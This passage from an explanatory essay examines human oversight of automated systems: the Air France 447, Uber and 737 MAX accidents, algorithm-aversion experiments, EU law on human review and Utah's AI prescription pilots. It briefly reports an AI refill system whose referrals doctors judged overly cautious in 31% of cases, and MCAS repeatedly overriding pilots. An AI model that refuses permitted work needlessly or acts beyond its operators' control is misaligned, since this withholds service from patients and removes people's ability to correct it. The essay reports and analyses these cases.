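Patriot's procedures were also suited to a war with far more enemy missiles, relative to friendly aircraft, than there were in Iraq. Automatic firing makes sense against a heavy missile attack, when a minute's delay could be fatal. In Iraq, the Defense Science Board counted nine enemy missile attacks and about 41,000 coalition flights. If every flight had passed within a Patriot's range, a system that misclassified one in 20,000 as a missile would have made about two such errors. The operators could have caught these errors only with information from outside the system, and they had very little.

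### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured the airspeed of an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The airspeed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers switched to a mode without stall protection. The captain had left the cockpit to rest. One of the two co-pilots took the controls and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

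The co-pilots could still see the aircraft's altitude, the angle of its nose and its engine power, and some airspeed readings became valid again within a minute. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped because the software rejected angle-of-attack readings at very low airspeeds. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

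*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigators, BEA, traced the Air France 447 accident to inconsistent airspeed readings and to "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path" (quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report*, 2012). The crew never recognised the stall, and the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The automation did the routine flying, and people then had to handle a problem they had never practised, as Bainbridge had warned in 1983.

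The failure was survivable. BEA studied 13 earlier flights on which Airbus crews had lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising, and none had crashed. An automated system could probably also have kept the aircraft flying by holding the nose angle and engine power steady until the readings recovered. But the automation on this aircraft had no rule for doing so, and without pilots nothing would have been controlling the aircraft.

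### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). The software first classified her as a vehicle and then changed the classification several times. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians outside marked crossings. With 1.2 seconds left, it identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, but it was too late for the car to stop. Uber had also programmed a one-second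 delay before emergency braking, to reduce unnecessary stops.

Unlike the Patriot crews, the operator had a direct view of the danger. The American accident investigator NTSB concluded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her less hard. But the operator had spent about a third of the trip looking towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and she looked up only about a second before the impact. NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency.

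Five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, Streetsblog USA reported. It had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking system because the system was incompatible with Uber's software. When Volvo later simulated the crash with that system on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 runs. So a second automatic safeguard would probably have helped more than a bored operator. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have detected Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

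### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Uber operator had a clear view but wasn't looking. The pilots in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes were paying close attention, and the first crew had several minutes to respond, but Boeing hadn't given them the information they needed to understand the fault.

The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward. At high angles of attack, these engines tended to push the nose up. To compensate, Boeing added a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds. Pilots could reverse the movement with a switch on the control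 column, but five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS would start again if the reading was still high.

Pilots could stop MCAS completely with two cutoff switches and then adjust the tail by hand with a wheel. However, Boeing had persuaded the FAA that the pilots' manual didn't need to describe MCAS. The company reasoned that an MCAS fault would look like a *runaway stabiliser*, in which the tail keeps moving by itself, and that pilots already knew how to stop one. Its safety analysis assumed that they would react within a few seconds. The US House transport committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. The NTSB pointed out in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

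The fault first appeared on 28 October 2018, when a Lion Air 737 MAX left Bali with a replacement sensor that read 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain, with a third pilot in the cockpit to help, used the cutoff switches, adjusted the tail by hand and landed safely in Jakarta. Afterwards, the crew reported some of the warnings, but not the continuous stall warning or their use of the cutoff switches. Engineers worked on the reported problems, and the aircraft took off again the next morning with the same sensor.

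The new crew, on Flight 610, received a stall warning, conflicting speeds and conflicting altitudes almost as soon as they left the ground. An alert should have appeared because the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a software error limited it to aircraft with an optional display, which this one lacked. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections. The aircraft dived into the sea about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

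Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in their 2019 final report. These included MCAS's reliance on one sensor, Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the missing information in the manuals, the incomplete report from the previous flight and the crew's difficulty handling many alarms at once.

After the crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots about the cutoff switches, and Boeing told airlines that MCAS existed. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 just after take-off. The crew used the cutoff switches, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel by hand. They apparently switched the electric system back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS. The NTSB and BEA agreed that MCAS played a central part, but objected that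 the Ethiopian report had neglected the crew's mistakes, such as leaving the engines at take-off power.

MCAS acted without the pilots' approval, but they could interrupt it, so they were on the loop. Both crews had the authority and the switches to correct it, but the first didn't know what they were correcting, and the second knew only part of it.

Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, and American airlines couldn't fly it again for 20 months. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. Boeing also fixed the missing alert, and the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator. Pilots still don't approve MCAS's commands, but these system-level changes prevent a single bad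 sensor from making it push the nose down repeatedly.

The correction could have come sooner. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or roughly one every two or three years. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software, and the second crash came three months later.

### What counts of human error leave out

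Investigators attribute most accidents at least partly to human error. According to *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety During an In-Flight Airspeed Failure* (Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, 2017), an estimate often repeated in aviation puts the share at 70% to 80%, and crews are a causal factor in over 60% of fatal accidents involving large transport aircraft. Some people conclude that removing the crew would prevent most accidents. In a 2016 plan for air taxis, Uber noted that pilot error was a leading cause of deaths and argued for full autonomy "as quickly as possible".

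Uber's fatal crash shows the flaw in this argument. The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause, so the crash counts as human error, but the car would also have hit Herzberg with nobody behind the wheel. An investigator can be right that a person should have prevented an accident even if the machine would have had the same accident alone.

Accident counts also leave out the failures that people prevented. Suppose 1,000 flights have a dangerous fault, and pilots handle it on 980 of them. The other 20 crash, and investigators find human error in 16 of those crashes. If the automation alone could handle 900 of the 1,000 faults, removing the pilots would increase crashes from 20 to 100, even though someone who looked only at the 20 crashes might expect it to prevent 16 of them. Pilots also crash aircraft that have no fault, and a fair comparison would subtract those crashes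 from the ones they prevent.

*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, by a NASA team (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019), argues that aviation's accident data leave out the successes, and compares this to a problem that the statistician Abraham Wald worked on in the Second World War. The military had mapped the bullet holes on aircraft that returned from missions and planned to add armour where the holes were. Wald advised putting the armour where there were no holes, because aircraft hit in those places hadn't come back and so were missing from the data.

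Many successes go unrecorded because nobody thinks they are worth reporting. Pilots and air traffic controllers told Holbrook and colleagues that coping with routine disturbances was simply part of their job, and existing reporting systems focus on what went wrong. Secrecy can also hide a rescue, as it hid Petrov's until the 1990s. A full report of how Lion Air's first crew had saved their aircraft might have kept it on the ground the next day.

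### Attempts to count the rescues

Researchers can find rescues that nobody reported by studying flight recorder data. Holbrook and colleagues examined 1,000 flights, half of which had flown too fast at 1,000 feet on the way down, and used software to identify which earlier conditions tended to come before the excessive speed. They then looked for flights that had those conditions but didn't end up too fast. On one of them, the pilot had selected a lower speed in time. The researchers couldn't tell from recorder data alone why a pilot did this, so they also wanted pilots' own accounts.

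Deviations from procedure are similarly hard to interpret. An earlier study of more than 10 million flights into American airports found that only 12.4% fully followed the published altitude and route for their arrival. Some of the other crews may have made mistakes, but many were probably avoiding bad weather or following new instructions from controllers.

The most widely quoted count comes from a calculation in the slides of a talk by Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*. He started with 244 million airline departures and 388 accidents worldwide between 2007 and 2016. He assumed that human error contributed to 80% of the accidents and that pilots dealt with a malfunction on 20% of the other flights:

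| | Flights without an accident | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots managed a malfunction, or human error contributed | 48,799,922 | 310 |
| Neither | 195,199,690 | 78 |

Dividing 48.8 million by 310 gives about 157,000. The British pilots' union BALPA presents this as a NASA estimate that pilots intervene about 157,000 times to keep flights safe for every pilot error that contributes to an accident. *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in the magazine of the American pilots' union ALPA, uses the same figure but calls it a thought exercise, closer to Holbrook's own description, "a thought experiment".

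The 20% figure comes from a 2013 report by PARC/CAST, a working group of American regulators and the aviation industry. The group's evidence included the notes of trained observers on 9,155 flights. The figure covers malfunctions that needed some action from the crew. Many of these would not have caused an accident if the crew had done nothing, and automation could have dealt with some of the others, so the 157,000 interventions prevented fewer than 157,000 accidents.

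The figure is more useful as a break-even rate. Suppose removing pilots would have prevented all 310 accidents involving human error, and automation would have introduced no new errors. Even on these assumptions, which favor automation, pilots would have prevented more accidents than they contributed to if more than one in 157,000 of their interventions stopped an accident that automation alone would have had. They prevented about 4,900 accidents if the true share was one in 10,000, but only about 49 if it was one in a million, in which case removing them would have made flying safer. We can't tell from Holbrook's data which share is closer to the truth.

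Collecting rescues doesn't provide that share either. Sarter and colleagues chose their 14 accidents because the crews had prevented a worse outcome, so every crew in the sample succeeded. Some of those crews had also contributed to the danger. In 2001, the pilots of Air Transat Flight 236 failed to recognise a fuel leak and pumped more fuel towards it. When both engines stopped over the Atlantic, they glided to an airport in the Azores, and everyone on board survived. The rescue would have been unnecessary if an automated system had handled the leak correctly.

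A simulator allows a better comparison, because researchers can give many crews the same fault. Etherington and colleagues did this with a failure of the airspeed readings and varied the number of pilots at the controls, so their design can measure what a second pilot contributes. To estimate what pilots contribute to an automated aircraft, researchers would also have to run the same faults with nobody in the cockpit, and include faults that the aircraft's designers hadn't anticipated, such as two false readings 1.2 seconds apart.

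## Surveys, responsibility and legal requirements for human review

Most airline passengers would probably want pilots in the cockpit whatever such an experiment found. Customers may insist on human review, and the law may require it, even where nobody has shown that it prevents errors.

### Losing trust after a mistake

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied how people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. In their first study, 361 participants acted as university admissions officers and had to predict how well past business students had done, using facts such as test scores and work experience. Some first watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the true results, some made 15 predictions themselves, some did both, and the rest did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a bonus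 of up to $10.

The model was more accurate than people in all five studies, but it made mistakes. Participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues call this *algorithm aversion* and explain that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. For example, a driver may stop trusting her satnav after one traffic jam but keep trusting herself after choosing a slow route.

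Many writers have treated this as a general dislike of algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that the 2015 paper is about the effect of seeing an algorithm err, not how often people use algorithms. In one of their experiments, 88% of participants chose an algorithm's advice over another person's.

It can be reasonable to lose trust in a machine faster than in a person, because every copy of the machine may have the same fault. But this doesn't excuse the participants who had seen the model's predictions alongside their own and still chose the less accurate forecaster.

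### Letting people adjust the answer

The same three researchers tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). In three studies, participants were considerably more likely to choose an imperfect algorithm over their own forecasts if they could modify its answers, and they made better forecasts as a result. The preference held even when the researchers severely restricted the changes participants could make.

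Sele and Chugunova (2024) found a less encouraging result in *Putting a human in the loop*. They asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how 20 American pupils had done in a maths test. Before each group of five pupils, participants chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers had matched the two sources to within two percentile points, and told participants that each was wrong by 15 to 20 points on average. The estimate became the final prediction for 108 participants, while the other 184 could adjust it first.

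Participants who could adjust the algorithm's estimates chose it 73% of the time, compared with 66% for those who couldn't. The option also raised their confidence in their predictions from 41 to 48 on a 100-point scale, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to change badly wrong estimates than slightly wrong ones, and when they did change the badly wrong ones, they tended to make smaller changes.

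The participants knew little about American schools and saw the same facts as the model, so they had no obvious way to recognise its worst errors. In a summary on Oxford Law Blogs, Sele and Chugunova say the balance between uptake and accuracy will depend on the system's reliability, the reviewer's expertise and whether the reviewer can understand the system's inputs.

The two results are compatible because the participants had different alternatives to the algorithm. In the 2018 studies, people who rejected the algorithm used their own, worse forecasts. Suppose an algorithm is wrong by 15 points on average and people by 20. If people use the algorithm 40% of the time when they can't adjust it, the average error is 18 points. If letting them adjust it raises its error to 16 points but also raises its use to 70%, the average error falls to 17.2. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, the alternative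 was an equally accurate source, so higher uptake couldn't improve the predictions.

An organisation that can use the algorithm's answers directly would get an average error of 15 points in this example, so it gains nothing from making the algorithm more acceptable to its staff. If it needs their cooperation, it could limit the size of their adjustments, since people seem to accept tight limits. But this would also limit how much staff could improve the answers. For example, a reviewer who can change a dose by only 5% can't correct a tenfold overdose.

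### What a preference can justify

At the end of the experiment, the vast majority of Sele and Chugunova's participants said that a person should almost always monitor an algorithm's decisions. They had received no feedback while making their predictions, so they could not have known that adjustments were making the predictions worse.

Surveys often leave the reviewer's role unclear. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 American adults how large a role AI should play in various tasks. About 70% thought it should play at least a small role in searching for fraud in claims for government benefits. A benefits agency can't use this result to decide whether its software should stop payments without an official's approval, because a respondent could want AI to find suspicious claims and an official to decide each one.

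Even a clear preference for human review isn't evidence that reviewers prevent harm. If people want a reviewer to catch the machine's mistakes, they lose that reason when evidence shows that she doesn't catch them. But people who want somebody to listen to them may still have reason to want a reviewer, even if she doesn't reduce errors.

Patients' preferences can also affect results. Suppose fully automated screening finds 90% of the cancers among people who attend, and screening with a human reviewer finds 88%. If more than about 2% of people stay away because no doctor will read their scans, the automated programme will find fewer cancers overall. A clinic should therefore measure attendance as well as accuracy.

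A patient's wish to see a human doctor is a good reason to offer her one, but a much weaker reason to deny an automated service to another patient who would otherwise wait for weeks. Public services are different because a benefits claimant can't take her claim to another agency. Voters could reasonably decide that an official should make such decisions for everyone, even if the decisions would be less accurate, as long as they know roughly how much less accurate.

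### Who answers for a harmful decision?

Some people want a human in the loop because they believe someone must be accountable for a harmful decision. Software can't be fired or made to pay compensation. If a doctor signs every prescription, an injured patient knows whom to hold responsible.

However, a person or company can be responsible for a decision without having approved it. Carmakers are responsible for faulty brakes, even though they don't approve each use of the brakes. A hospital or manufacturer can also usually pay more compensation than an individual reviewer and has more power to fix the fault.

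In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a nominal overseer can take the blame for a failure they had little control over. She called such operators *moral crumple zones* because they absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and Air France Flight 447. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that badly designed oversight can give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

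Prosecutors did not charge Uber after the fatal crash in Arizona, but the car's operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had some control over the outcome, but none over the software's design or Uber's decisions to disable Volvo's emergency braking and remove the second operator.

Shifting blame to reviewers can also make accidents more likely. Suppose a fault will lead to £10 million in claims, and the developer could fix it for £2 million. A developer who had to pay all the claims would fix it. If reviewers and their insurers had to pay nine-tenths of the claims, the developer would be spending £2 million to avoid £1 million in claims, and might leave the fault in place.

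Reviewers should still answer for errors they could have caught with the time, information and authority they had. A doctor who ignores an obvious overdose, for example, has failed at her job. The organisation should answer for all other errors.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan is a typical example. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

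The word "solely" may create a loophole. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) warn that people may lose the GDPR's protection once a human takes part in the decision. A lender might then pay someone to confirm every refusal with a click, and applicants would lose their right to contest the result.

Regulators and courts have narrowed this gap. The European Data Protection Supervisor would treat such refusals as effectively automated. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

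It is still hard to tell from outside whether a reviewer is thinking. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Staff can confirm or change its assessment, and they agree with it 96.8% of the time, even though only 18% of its positive predictions are correct. Such high agreement could reflect rubber-stamping, or it could reflect careful review if most of the assessments were of low risk and correct.

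Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers to build "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems used for hiring and credit scoring, as well as AI in many medical devices. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

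Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop may be enough. A stricter rule applies to systems that use biometric data, such as faces, to identify people at a distance. Two people usually have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Under the original Act, these duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Whether an employer or lender already has to comply therefore depends on that postponement.

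The trial of physicians in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI showed that knowing about automation bias doesn't reliably prevent it. An organisation could train its overseers and give them a stop button without knowing how many errors they would catch.

### Testing the overseers first

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, made this criticism in 2022 after examining 41 policies that required human oversight. In a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, he says the policies assume "that people are able to effectively oversee algorithmic decision-making". In his view, the evidence suggests that people often can't, and the policies then do harm by making flawed algorithms seem acceptable and helping agencies avoid responsibility for the results.

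Green proposes putting the burden of proof on institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Many agencies could meet the second requirement by planting errors among the cases their reviewers check. If a benefits office's reviewers overturned only a tenth of the wrongful refusals it planted, the office couldn't honestly present them as claimants' main protection.

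However, evidence that reviewers fail doesn't show whether to remove the reviewers or the algorithm. Suppose officials working alone wrongly refuse 8% of valid claims, the algorithm alone wrongly refuses 5%, and reviewers don't change the algorithm's results. If the refusals are equally harmful, claimants are better off with the algorithm, even without reviewers. If the algorithm wrongly refuses 12%, they are better off with the officials. Green's proposal should therefore require the existing process to pass the same test, or it could keep a bad process in place just because it is already there.

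### Licensing the system

Regulators require doctors to pass exams, work under supervision and keep a licence that can be withdrawn, but they don't approve every decision a doctor makes. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) raised the possibility of licensing AI in a similar way. At the time, Congress was considering a bill that would let AI prescribe medicines without human sign-off.

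Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel developed the idea in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), which concerns systems that make care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. They published it in April, four months before Wachter and Emanuel took opposite sides in the dispute over whether doctors improve on AI.

Bergman explained the proposal to Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. A system would first have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the American medical licensing exam, and pass any relevant specialist exams. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would receive a licence for particular tasks in a particular setting. A licence might let it take medical histories and recommend next steps,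 but not prescribe.

The licence would last one or two years, with monitoring throughout. A new federal office, funded by developers' fees, would certify the systems. Hospitals would also have to test each system on their own patients, because a developer's good results may not carry over, as hospitals discovered with the sepsis model.

The exams would be the weakest part of the evidence, because exam questions supply the relevant facts. The supervised period would be more informative, but it could miss rare failures. If a system treated 3,000 patients without a serious error, its error rate could still be one in 1,000, and at that rate it would make 1,000 serious errors in a million patients. The evidence behind a new doctor's licence is no stronger, but a doctor will treat far fewer patients than a widely used model. However, a regulator could suspend every copy of the model at once.

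If a developer updated the model every month, an annual renewal would also come after about 12 versions, most of which nobody had supervised.

Without case-by-case review, patients also depend on the system to detect when a case needs a doctor. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA’s pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, compare the supervising doctor to a school principal who learns about a problem only when a student turns up at the office. They think AI is much worse at flagging uncertainty than at answering medical questions. A supervised trial should therefore include cases the system should refuse, and count how many it refers to a doctor.

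### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has begun to test a similar staged approach. In January 2026, it agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for 12 months. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically didn't allow this, but that Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

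The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* with Doctronic (2026) describes how the company's software renews prescriptions. Patients prove their identity and photograph their medicine or its label. The software checks the prescription against pharmacy records, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It either sends a renewal to the pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor. It can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled drugs. Pharmacists can refer any renewal to a doctor, and patients can ask for a doctor at any point.

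In September, a second company, Nolla Health, began a pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne treatments that patients apply to the skin. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes its stages, which are much like Doctronic's:

| Stage | Doctronic's renewals | Nolla Health's acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor approves each one, for 250 patients | A doctor approves each one, for 100 patients |
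| 2 | Doctors review every decision afterwards, for 1,000 patients | A doctor reviews them afterwards, every day, for 500 patients |
| 3 | Doctors review a random sample | Doctors review a sample every week |

Both pilots therefore begin with a human in the loop and move towards full automation with system-level correction.

In May, Utah published Doctronic's results for the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They thought 31% of the referrals were overly cautious.

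Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second doctor reviewed the disputed renewals. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of all recommended renewals. In 100 requests, the AI would thus recommend about two renewals that neither doctor would approve and refer about nine patients unnecessarily.

These figures measure agreement, not patients' health, and the doctors worked for Doctronic. The doctors also judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. If the AI had failed to ask about a dangerous symptom, they might have agreed with a renewal that a doctor who spoke to the patient would have refused. The state has started an independent review.

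About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office also said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. After seven months, doctors were still approving every renewal, so the pilot had not yet tested renewals without a doctor's approval.

Even if none of the 250 patients in the first stage came to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%. If reviewers checked all 1,000 patients in the second stage and found no serious errors, the upper limit for that stage would be 0.3%. But Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check only 10% of second-stage cases, although the agreement calls for checking all of them. If those 100 cases contained no serious errors, the upper limit would be 3%.

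The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. It asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical judgement. The state continued the pilot and set up a joint working group with the board.

Responsibility for injuries is also unsettled. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello of Stanford explains that the state will not enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract. The contract preserves patients' right to seek legal remedies, but Mello finds it unclear how far the company would be accountable for injuries. She also worries that a company could make significant changes to an accepted system without the scrutiny the original version received.

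Nolla Health's pilot reduces the possible harm by limiting what the AI can do. The system doesn't treat severe acne or prescribe oral medicines, and it can choose only from treatments approved in advance. If none of its first 600 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 0.5%. That may be enough evidence for a mild acne cream, which is unlikely to do serious harm even when it is the wrong choice, but far too little for a blood thinner.
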